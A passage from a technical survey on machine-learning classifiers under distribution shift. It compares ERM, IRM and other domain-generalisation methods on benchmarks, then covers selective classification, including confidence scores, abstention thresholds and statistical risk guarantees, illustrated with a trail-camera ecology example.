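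ERM chooses colour because colour's average error is 15%, against 25% for shape. Minimising the worst training-domain error leads to the same choice, since colour's worst error is 20%, still below 25%. Reweighting the domains doesn't change the choice either, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, a solution to worst-domain training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain errors.

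A third training domain could change which feature is selected. If it is the same size as the others and colour is right 60% of the time there, colour's average accuracy is 76.7%, so ERM still selects it. Worst-domain training switches to shape, because colour's worst accuracy is now below shape's 75%. ERM also switches once colour's accuracy in the third domain falls below 55%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a similar experiment. Adding a domain where colour was right 70% of the time left a large gap between worst-case and typical accuracy, but adding one where colour was usually wrong made the gap much smaller.

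Worst-group training can work without a new domain if the groups are combinations of label and colour. Predictions based on colour are then always wrong in two of the four groups, while predictions based on shape are right 75% of the time in all four. But someone has to suspect colour beforehand and record it for every training image, and a developer who knows that much could simply remove the colour.

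IRM needs only the difference between colour's accuracy in the two domains, 80% and 90%. Suppose a network uses only colour and always assigns a probability of 85% to the label that matches the colour. This is too confident for the first domain and not confident enough for the second, so IRMv1 adds a penalty of about 0.0075 for each. A network that uses shape and assigns its answer a probability of 75% has no penalty in either domain. However, its ordinary loss, the sum of the two domains' average $-\log p_y$, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour network. The shape network therefore has the lower total only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

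In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) was 87.4% accurate in the training domains and 17.1% accurate in the test domain, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was 70.8% and 66.9% accurate. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0% in the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for digit shape and one for colour, and finds that the ERM predictor is still wrong 90% of the time when the correlation between colour and label reverses, so the failure does not depend on how neural networks process images.

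IRM's theoretical support is narrower than this success suggests. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number required grows with the size of the representation. They had no such proof for non-linear networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

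Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the coloured-digit test, using each of the three domains in turn as the test domain. The table gives the average accuracies.

| How they selected the model | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage only when settings were selected using the test domain. When the training domains agree about colour, a model that relies on it scores well on held-out training images, so selecting on those images favours settings that undo the effect of the penalty. ERM's 52.0% also fits the earlier calculation. When the training data include the 10% domain, colour is right at most half the time, so ERM should use shape. The expected accuracies on the three test domains would then be 75%, 75%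 and 10%, which average 53.3%.

### DomainBed and WILDS

The coloured digits were one of seven datasets in DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare methods under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times.

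When models were selected on held-out images from the training domains, ERM's accuracy averaged 67.0% across the datasets. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features' averages and covariances similar in every domain, reached 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three selection methods. On trail-camera photographs from four locations, ERM's accuracy was 47.2%, or 52.7% with oracle selection, so better model selection could have helped more than most of the specialised training methods did.

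ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied image augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that the same changes might improve rival methods. Much of the earlier progress had been measured against a weak baseline, as Vaze and colleagues later found in open-set recognition.

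Koh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on WILDS. For the trail-camera data, they used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The in-distribution column shows ERM's performance without the shift, and the other columns show performance with it.

| Dataset and measure | In-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
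|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail cameras, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour tissue from a new hospital, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Satellite images, worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The special methods clearly helped only on the toxic comments. The task there was to do well on groups already present in the training data, such as comments that mention a particular religion, and the group on which the classifier did worst was a small minority. Giving that group more weight addresses the problem directly, but a new camera site has no such group in the training data to reweight.

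These results date from 2020, and classifiers have since benefited from pretraining on much larger datasets. The comparisons still show that a method designed for shifted inputs does not necessarily beat careful ordinary training.

### Whether accuracy on familiar inputs predicts accuracy on shifted ones

ERM's strong results would make sense if the classifier that does best on familiar photographs also did best at new sites. *Accuracy on the Line* presents evidence for this from more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plots each model's accuracy on shifted inputs against its accuracy on familiar ones, using a probit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

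The fit was almost perfect for a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set ($R^2$ = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit to a line) and strong for satellite images (0.984). For trail-camera images, $R^2$ was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 among those trained from scratch. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

The paper derives such a line from a simple model with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

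$$\mathrm{probit}(\text{accuracy after the shift}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{probit}(\text{accuracy before it})$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar inputs is about 81.5% accurate on shifted ones, and one that is 95% accurate on familiar inputs is about 87.5% accurate on shifted ones. Raising accuracy on familiar inputs then also raises it on shifted ones, but a gap remains.

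The same paper shows that the relationship does not hold for every shift. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue slides, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A straight line also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 images with random noise added ($R^2$ = 0.44), but fit much better (0.93) when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images. This agrees with the theory, which predicts a line when the shift rescales the variation in the data without changing its pattern.

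The coloured digits reverse the relationship, since the rule with the higher training accuracy has the lower test accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce such a negative correlation. The coloured-digit example also depends on label noise, because without the flipped labels shape would always be right and colour would offer no advantage in accuracy.

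In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that ERM does well on popular benchmarks, and in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, because these benchmarks lack the shifts in false cues that would harm a classifier relying on them. A defender of the benchmarks could reply that several of them contain real changes of camera, hospital or region. If real changes seldom reverse a cue, ERM is a sensible choice.

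*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) weakens that reply by finding subsets of existing benchmarks on which models that are more accurate on familiar images do worse. Its method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test images for these subsets, some of which contain more than half of the test images. In one example, models were trained on images from three trail-camera locations and tested at a fourth, and the false cue was daylight.

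An average can hide such a reversal. Suppose that, at the new site, the example classifier gets 105 of 140 daytime photographs right and 35 of 60 night-time ones, for its total of 140 correct answers. A replacement that is more accurate at the old cameras gets 126 of the daytime photographs right but only 27 of the night-time ones. Overall accuracy at the new site rises from 70% to 76.5%, but night-time accuracy falls from 58% to 45%, so the replacement would be worse for an ecologist studying nocturnal animals.

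A search for subsets with a negative correlation may find some by chance, so it matters whether the images in each subset have something in common. The paper describes its subsets as semantically coherent and distinguishes them from the images that models most often get wrong, on which the correlation is close to zero. The effect can be large in medicine. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

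False cues also make it harder to estimate accuracy at a new site without labels. One technique measures how often two classifiers agree on the new photographs, because agreement often follows the same linear pattern as accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that with a false cue in the data, both patterns bend into a crescent and agreement no longer matches accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that a range of estimation methods failed on groups defined by a strong false cue. On a set of photographs and drawings divided by object category, with no such cue, the average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.64 to 0.79. An ecologist therefore still needs some labelled photographs from the new site, including night-time ones if she suspects that daylight is a false cue.

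### Pretraining on data that may contain the shift

Most image classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large general collection. *Accuracy on the Line* found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted inputs. For satellite images, pretrained networks followed the same line relating the two accuracies as networks without pretraining, but for trail cameras they followed a different one. The paper suggests that this is because ImageNet shows animals and scenes from more angles than the training cameras do. Satellite images are all taken from directly overhead, so varied viewpoints would help less there.

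If this explanation is right, some of the change was new to the trail-camera training set but not to the network. Prior exposure of this kind is harder to rule out with web-scale collections. A network pretrained on millions of sketches is not generalising to an unseen style when it recognises a sketch of a dog, even if the developers fine-tuned it only on photographs.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* filters LAION, a large web collection of captioned images, into two training sets, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. Each excludes the visual styles found in its matching test set, so researchers can train CLIP on one of them and then test it on styles it has not seen.

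Similar data in pretraining does not guarantee success, though. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that methods built on web-scale networks have dramatically improved benchmark results, and examines whether the methods themselves are getting better. Earlier work had found that pretrained networks used without further training do better on images that resemble their pretraining data. The paper found that this resemblance had only a limited effect after further training on several domains, so contamination may not explain the whole improvement.

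Large-scale pretraining has not solved the trail-camera problem either, since BioCLIP 2's results were uneven across the cameras in Jeon and colleagues' study. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

If a network correctly identifies the animals at an ecologist's new site, it makes little difference to her whether it generalised or was trained on many similar sites. The distinction matters when she uses a benchmark score to predict accuracy at an unusual site. A score on scenes common on the web is weak evidence of how the network will perform on infrared photographs of a cave entrance. Unpublished photographs from the intended site, taken after the pretraining data were collected, would be a better test.

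### Errors that remain when the system must answer

No training objective can prevent the 100 errors on the new species. Some photographs of known species are also impossible to classify reliably, because the change has removed the information that distinguishes one species from another. For a given set of inputs, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\right]$$

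Suppose 40 of the 200 photographs from the new site are so dark that each is equally likely to show a deer or a fox. Even the best classifier would get about 20 of them wrong, which limits its expected accuracy at the site to 90%. With the new species included, it would average at least 120 errors on the 1,000 photographs.

The theory behind IRM excludes such cases because Arjovsky and colleagues consider only changes that do not "destroy too much information" about the label. They also describe a variant of worst-domain training that subtracts a baseline from each domain's error, to keep the hardest sites from dominating and to focus training on errors it might be able to reduce. Setting that baseline requires an estimate of how hard each site is.

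Koh and colleagues suggest separating the difficulty of a site from the effect of the shift by adding some labelled data from the test domain to the training set and testing on the rest. This raised accuracy at detecting wheat heads in photographs from new countries from 49.6% to 63.3%, so at least 13.7 points of the shortfall came from the shift rather than from the images themselves. The ecologists could do the same with photographs from their new site. If accuracy stays low, either the photographs lack the necessary information or the network cannot use it. Asking an expert to name the animals in a sample would help to show which.

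## Choosing which predictions to withhold under distribution shift

When a photograph is too dark to tell a deer from a fox, a selective classifier can pass it to a person instead of guessing. This requires a score that identifies doubtful photographs and a suitable threshold on that score. Distribution shift can make the score unreliable or the threshold unsuitable.

### Chow's rule

In Chow's formulation, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $\varepsilon$. A classifier that answers with class $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$, so its best answer is the most probable class, with an expected cost of

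$$1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)$$

Abstaining adds a loss of $\varepsilon$ whatever the photograph shows, so the classifier should answer when its chance of error is below $\varepsilon$ and abstain when it is above. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimises the expected total, because the total is a sum over inputs and no decision affects any other. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an error adds as much loss as five abstentions. A photograph that is equally likely to show a deer or a fox has a 50% chance of error, so the classifier should abstain.

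The cost of abstaining can also differ between inputs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost $c(x)$, which would suit a team with one overworked specialist for bats and plenty of volunteers for deer. Other teams have a fixed amount of time for checking but no obvious cost to assign to it. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), in 1957 Chow solved both the fixed-cost problem and the problem with a limit on the abstention rate. In both, the system withholds the predictions most likely to be wrong, and only the threshold differs.

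The rule remains correct under distribution shift if $P(k \mid x)$ describes the inputs the system now receives. When new classes can appear, the probabilities of the listed classes add up to less than one. Suppose softmax gives "deer" a probability of 0.84, but there is a 30% chance that the animal belongs to an unlisted species. Even if 0.84 is the correct probability given that the species is listed, "deer" is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.84, or about 0.59. The chance of error is then 41% instead of 16%, so at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the system should abstain.

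The rule doesn't need exact values for these probabilities, which nobody knows. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, for two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.8. A score that ranks inputs correctly by their chance of error is enough, provided that the threshold falls where that chance equals $\varepsilon$.

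### From a score to a deployed threshold

After choosing a score, a developer sets the threshold using a labelled calibration set, which should not have been used in training. The system then applies that threshold unchanged to new inputs, whose labels are unknown. Suppose the ecologists use 700 photographs from the old cameras for calibration. If they accept the 560 with the highest scores and the model mislabels 28 of those, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%.

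Most published comparisons of scores don't include choosing a threshold. Liang and colleagues compute risk-coverage curves directly on test sets and leave the choice of calibration set and threshold to future work. For a given classifier, their main measure, AURC, depends only on how the score orders the inputs. A low AURC means that a good threshold exists, but a developer still needs a way to find it.

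### Why softmax rankings depend on logit scale

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number $\lambda$ changes none of its predictions. It does change the softmax probabilities, and can change which of two inputs has the higher one. With the logits in descending order, $z^{(1)} \geq z^{(2)} \geq \dots$, the largest softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda\,(z^{(1)} - z^{(j)})}}$$

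Suppose a classifier scores two inputs over ten classes. For input A, the top class scores 1 higher than one other class and so much higher than the remaining eight that they are negligible. For input B, the top class scores 1.5 higher than each of the other nine.

| Scale $\lambda$ | Softmax, A | Softmax, B | Margin, A | Margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.332 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 5 | 7.5 |

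At scale 1, B's nine rivals together have two thirds of the probability, so A ranks higher. As the scale grows, the closest rival matters more relative to the number of rivals, and the order reverses at $2\ln 9$, or about 4.4. The logit margin, $z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}$, is larger for B at every scale.

Liang and colleagues prove that, as $\lambda$ grows without limit, ranking by the largest softmax probability becomes ranking by the margin. The same holds for two other common softmax scores, one based on entropy. They find it disturbing that rescaling the logits could improve or worsen a softmax score's results without changing the classifier's accuracy.

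A stable order can still be wrong. If the probabilities at scale 1 are accurate, A's label is right 73% of the time and B's 33%, yet the margin ranks B above A. Liang and colleagues say there is no canonical scale, but temperature scaling offers one candidate, the scale at which the probabilities best fit the calibration labels. However, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling made probabilities much more accurate but did not bring the ranking closer to a perfect one.

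Another remedy is to divide the logits by their overall size, which cancels any common scale, and use the largest result as the confidence score. Cattelan and Silva tested this on 84 ImageNet classifiers in *On selective classification under distribution shift* (2023). Many of the classifiers had confidence scores that worked far worse than their accuracy would suggest. Normalising the logits fixed these scores, and a classifier's accuracy then almost entirely determined how well it performed at selective classification.

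### Testing the margin

Liang and colleagues trace the logit margin to a rejection rule in a 1989 system for reading handwriting. They also propose a geometric version, which measures how far the features lie from each class's decision plane and takes the difference between the two largest distances.

To see which inputs each score rejects, Liang and colleagues made an artificial problem with four round clusters of points, one per class, arranged around the origin. The margin rejected points near the boundaries between classes, where a small change could alter the prediction, while softmax tended to reject points near the origin. The margin still had the better risk-coverage curve after small random displacements of the points. Large displacements mixed the classes thoroughly, and the margin was then no longer better at high coverage. Liang and colleagues consider this case less worrying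 because nobody would deploy a classifier that poor. But a shift can make a good classifier poor after deployment, when there are no labels with which to detect the change.

They then compared scores on real classifiers. The ImageNet test contained ordinary, corrupted and new-class images, while the other two tests contained only familiar and covariate-shifted inputs. The Amazon task was to predict star ratings from review text, and the shift came from new reviewers. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, and lower values are better. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all classes, a smoothed version of the maximum logit.

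| Score | ImageNet | Trail cameras | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 5.43 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Largest softmax probability | 6.56 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 7.61 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 7.16 | 10.7 | 20.1 |
| Maximum logit | 8.33 | 27.9 | 14.4 |
| ViM | 10.7 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| Energy | 11.8 | 34.4 | 14.4 |

The margin's advantage on ImageNet was greatest at low coverage. Over the most confident 10% of predictions, its average risk was 0.34%, against 5.21% for softmax. In the same range on the trail cameras, softmax did better, with 1.38% against the margin's 1.84%, and on the reviews softmax was slightly better overall. So the margin is a sound default for a large image classifier, but the evidence does not favour it for every task. The evidence against energy and the maximum logit is stronger, since both did badly on the trail cameras,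 even though the maximum logit is a strong score for flagging new classes.

The trail-camera result is weaker evidence about shift than it appears. Adding the photographs from new sites, which outnumbered the familiar ones by about five to one, changed the margin's AURC only from 10.2 to 10.0. The new sites in this test were evidently no harder for the classifier and score together, whereas the ecologists' example depends on new sites being harder.

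Training a selector along with the classifier did not reliably help either. SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns when to abstain, matched the margin score on CIFAR-10 and did worse than both the margin score and the softmax score on ImageNet.

### Ranking by a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh's *Know When to Abstain*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, starts from the ideal score and works back to practical ones. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. The ideal score is

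$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) justifies setting a threshold on the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses, here "this prediction is right" and "this prediction is wrong". Among all rules that reject a given share of the right predictions, such a threshold accepts the fewest wrong ones.

This agrees with Chow's rule. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it receives, the chance that a prediction is right is

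$$\frac{a\,s(x)}{a\,s(x) + 1 - a}$$

which rises with $s(x)$, so both approaches put inputs in the same order. But the right threshold depends on accuracy. With a ratio of 4 and an accuracy of 90%, the chance of error is 2.7%. If accuracy falls to 70% at a new site and the ratio stays the same, the chance of error is 9.7%. At an abstention cost of 0.05, the system should answer in the first setting and abstain in the second, although the score has not changed.

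Heng and Soh prove that the largest softmax probability is an ideal score if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Their proof for the margin also requires nearly all the probability to fall on the top two classes. Input B, which has nine competing classes with equal probability, shows what can happen when this condition isn't met.

They propose two scores that avoid relying on the classifier's probabilities. Both divide the training images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong:

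- **Δ-MDS** measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class average among the wrongly labelled images, and subtracts the corresponding distance for the correctly labelled ones. It is ideal if the features in each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
- **Δ-KNN** makes the same comparison using an input's nearest neighbours in each group. If the typical distance is 2 to correctly labelled images and 3 to wrongly labelled ones, the score is $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but the proof requires unlimited data.

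Taking a difference discards how far an input is from the training set overall. An animal at distances of 20 and 21 from the two groups is unlike anything in the training set, yet Δ-KNN scores it 0.05, close to neutral, where an ordinary nearest-neighbour score would be very low. Heng and Soh get their best results by adding a multiple of a logit-based score, usually the margin, to the Δ-KNN score.

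The next table gives AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over ordinary ImageNet and three covariate-shifted versions, each mixed with ordinary images. The CLIP model classifies images by comparing them with the class names. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Score | EVA | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 5.43 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| Logit margin | 4.11 | 7.39 | 16.2 |
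| Mahalanobis distance | 5.60 | 13.9 | 39.9 |
| Δ-MDS | 4.18 | 7.81 | 21.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.31 | 7.32 | 25.3 |
| Δ-MDS with margin | 3.86 | 6.51 | 15.8 |
| Δ-KNN with margin | 4.00 | 6.43 | 16.0 |

Using the errors as well as the correct predictions greatly improved the distance scores. However, the margin alone gave most of the advantage over softmax, and it requires only one subtraction and no training images. Adding Δ-MDS to the margin lowered the AURC by about 6% for EVA and 2% for the ResNet-50. On the reviews, the best combination used softmax instead of the margin and scored 13.6, against 13.9 for softmax alone.

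Distances mattered more for new classes. Using Δ-MDS instead of the margin lowered EVA's AURC from 6.80 to 5.70, averaged over four collections of new-class images mixed with ImageNet. Combining the two brought no further improvement.

To choose between whole systems, Heng and Soh compare EVA's 3.86 with CLIP's 5.01, but CLIP's figure is an average over seven datasets and EVA's covers only four of them. On those four, CLIP's best result is 6.43, so the case for their recommendation of EVA is stronger than they report. Accuracy doesn't fully explain EVA's advantage, because its normalised AURC, which allows for the error rate, is also lower (0.157 against 0.187).

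### Whether training errors resemble later ones

In the theory, $p_c$ and $p_w$ include every input the system will receive, shifted or not, but Heng and Soh estimate them from the training set. The scores therefore depend on the assumption that errors after a shift will lie near the errors made in training.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the classifier's errors at the old cameras are mostly blurred badgers labelled as foxes, but at the new site it labels sharp, well-lit photographs of reddish dogs as foxes. The photographs' features lie among those of correctly labelled foxes, so both Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN give them high scores. Estimating $p_w$ is also difficult when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because it makes hardly any errors on that data.

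In the ImageNet experiments, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN did far better than softmax on shifted images with EVA and CLIP, so training errors must have carried over to some extent. With the ResNet-50, both did clearly worse than softmax when used alone. Heng and Soh cite the ResNet-50 results as evidence that their gains don't depend on large-scale pretraining, but this holds only when the scores are combined with the margin, and even then softmax did better on drawings.

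*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with systems that use language models to make decisions. An error predictor trained on familiar data and two example shifts learned to classify predictions on inputs far from the reference data as probably wrong. This worked for some later shifts, but it failed on a set of new classes that were unfamiliar but easy, and on knowledge questions that looked familiar but received confident wrong answers.

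Logit-based scores don't use past errors, but a shift can weaken them too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained networks on Earth-observation images and measured how much accuracy improved when a system withheld the 10% of predictions it was least confident in. The gain shrank to zero as the shift grew more severe, and for the most overconfident networks, withholding them lowered accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also found that the ranking of predictions moved further from perfect as covariate shift increased, including on tissue slides from another hospital.

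Cattelan and Silva are more optimistic, because scores that helped their ImageNet classifiers on familiar images gave similar gains under shift. The slight worsening that remained was what they would expect from the loss of accuracy. These findings are compatible if mild shifts mostly add low-confidence errors and severe ones add high-confidence errors. An ecologist can check which kind of shift she has by holding out some labelled sites, as she would to test generalisation, and comparing the margin, softmax and a combined score there. For Δ-KNN, she could also replace training errors with errors on held-out photographs, which are more plentiful and probably more like those the system will make in use.

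### When the threshold misses its target

Even a score that still ranks well can leave the system with far more errors than intended. Suppose the ecologists apply the threshold from their calibration, with its 80% coverage and 5% risk, to the 1,000 new photographs:

| Kind of input | Photographs | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 700 | 560 | 28 | 5% |
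| Covariate-shifted | 200 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| New-class | 100 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 710 | 82 | 11.5% |

The score partly works, since the system accepts 80% of the familiar photographs, 60% of those from the new site and 30% of those showing the new species. But the selective risk is still more than twice the target, and coverage has fallen to 71%. Without the new species, the system would misclassify 52 of the 680 photographs it accepted, a selective risk of 7.6%, so the new site alone is enough to push the risk above the target.

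In experiments with language models, the effect of a shift depended strongly on its direction. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold chosen on easy questions to keep risk below 10% gave a risk of 23.3% on hard ones. A threshold chosen on hard questions was safe on easy ones but made the system abstain on almost all of them.

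Thresholds sometimes transfer to new datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another, where the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets. *SIEVES* (2026) fixed one threshold per method on 3,695 examples and used it unchanged on five other datasets. It reports that scores transferred in many settings, but concludes that this does not show that risk is controlled under shift.

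### Guarantees that survive a shift

Statistical guarantees for selective classification differ mainly in what they allow to change between calibration and use.

| What changes | What the developer needs | What a guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Labelled calibration inputs | Selective risk, at a chosen level of confidence |
| How often each sort of input occurs, by a known ratio | The same, plus the ratio | Average selective risk |
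| The same, by an unknown ratio | Unlabelled new inputs and a good estimate of the ratio | Average selective risk, as the samples grow |
| The inputs, in any way at all | Unlabelled new inputs and a simple labelling rule that fits old and new inputs | Accepted errors, and abstentions on familiar inputs |
| The labels that go with given inputs, or the list of classes | Labelled inputs from the new setting | Selective risk in that setting |

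With no shift, the main concern is that the calibration sample may misstate the risk by chance. The estimated risk is 5%, from 28 errors among 560 accepted photographs, but the true risk could be higher. *SHIFT-JEV* accounts for this with the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper confidence limit on a proportion. For a threshold fixed beforehand, the bound is about 6.4% at 90% confidence, so the ecologists could not certify a risk below 5%. They could do so with 20 errors, because the bound would then be 4.8%.

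*SHIFT-JEV* proposes thresholds on one half of the calibration data and tests them on the other, from the strictest to the most lenient, to keep the choice of threshold from invalidating the guarantee. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system abstains on every input. Such a bound applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set, so the 11.5% risk in the example doesn't contradict it.

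When the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting can restore a guarantee. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration photographs were taken by day and 100 at night, while the new site has equal numbers of each. The weights are the new share divided by the old one, 0.5/0.9 for day and 0.5/0.1 for night:

| | Accepted | Wrong | Weight | Weighted accepted | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
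| Day | 750 | 15 | 0.56 | 417 | 8 |
| Night | 50 | 10 | 5 | 250 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 25 | | 667 | 58 |

The calibration risk was 3.1%, but the expected risk at the new site is 8.75%. Ten night-time errors now account for most of that estimate, which makes it unreliable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes more generally that large ratios may require larger calibration samples.

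Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, turn this idea into a guarantee for a batch of new inputs. If the ratio is known, their method keeps the expected share of errors among accepted predictions below a chosen limit, even with small samples. The limit applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. If the developer has to estimate the ratio, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the estimate converges to the true ratio. A refinement also works if the ratio estimate is wrong but a model of the errors is right.

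All of this assumes that the classifier is as likely as before to misclassify an input of a given appearance. The day-and-night calculation fails if night photographs at the new site are darker than those at the old ones. It also can't account for the 30 errors that the new species cause, whatever weights are chosen, because no calibration photograph shows those species.

A model can easily meet an upper limit on risk by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *Certify or Refuse* when a developer can also guarantee a minimum coverage. Checking risk requires labelled calibration inputs, but checking coverage requires only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, since acceptances can be counted without labels. If the ratio is known, halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest achievable coverage takes roughly four times as many inputs of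 both kinds.

If the developer knows only that the ratio stays below some maximum, Liu and colleagues prove that no procedure can reliably certify both targets for every such shift, however large the samples. Certification becomes possible if the developer divides the inputs into groups beforehand and the ratio is constant within each group, as in the day-and-night example. Even then, certificates are hard to obtain. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method with known ratios produced certificates in 583 and the method with estimated ratios in only 8, none of them false. A simpler method without a joint guarantee violated its targets in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues applied a question-answering system built on Wikipedia passages to news articles, their procedure could not certify any threshold.

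Abstention can give some protection against arbitrary changes in the inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that an algorithm can make few errors on test inputs chosen by an adversary while rarely abstaining on familiar ones. The algorithm needs the unlabelled test inputs before it decides, a requirement that *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes is unavoidable. The true labels must also follow a rule from a class of limited complexity, and a new species violates this condition because it has no correct label on the list. Nothing limits how often the algorithm abstains on shifted inputs, so it could meet the guarantee by rejecting every photograph from the new site.

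Labelling data from the new setting avoids most of these assumptions. If the ecologists check a random 200 of the photographs that the system accepts and find that it mislabelled 23, they can estimate the risk at 11.5%, with an upper bound of about 15% at 90% confidence. This estimate covers the new site and the new species in whatever proportions they occur. The ecologists can use the same sample to evaluate a stricter threshold, but to evaluate a more lenient one they would also have to label some of the photographs that the system rejected. They would need a fresh sample whenever the mix of sites or species changed.

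## Combining the goals in one system

A selective classifier with a single abstention penalty treats all wrong labels alike. Ecologists watching for an invasive species may mind far more when the system labels the invader "fox" than when it confuses a fox with a badger. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives the two mistakes separate penalties and calls the problem selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD), where "OOD" means new-class inputs only.

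### Three costs and the best rule

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best possible rule for a version with three costs. Let $P_{in}$ be the distribution of inputs from known classes and $P_{out}$ the distribution of new-class inputs. The aim is to minimise

$$c_{err}\,P_{in}(\text{accepted and wrong}) + c_{in}\,P_{in}(\text{abstained}) + c_{out}\,P_{out}(\text{accepted})$$

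where the three weights add up to one. Abstaining on a new-class input costs nothing.

As with Chow's rule, the system can choose the cheaper option for each input $x$ separately. Abstaining adds $c_{in}P_{in}(x)$ to the total. Answering with the most probable class adds $c_{err}P_{in}(x)\,(1-\max_k P_{in}(k \mid x))$ for the chance of mislabelling a known class, plus $c_{out}P_{out}(x)$ for the chance of accepting a new one. After dividing both by $P_{in}(x)$, the system should abstain when

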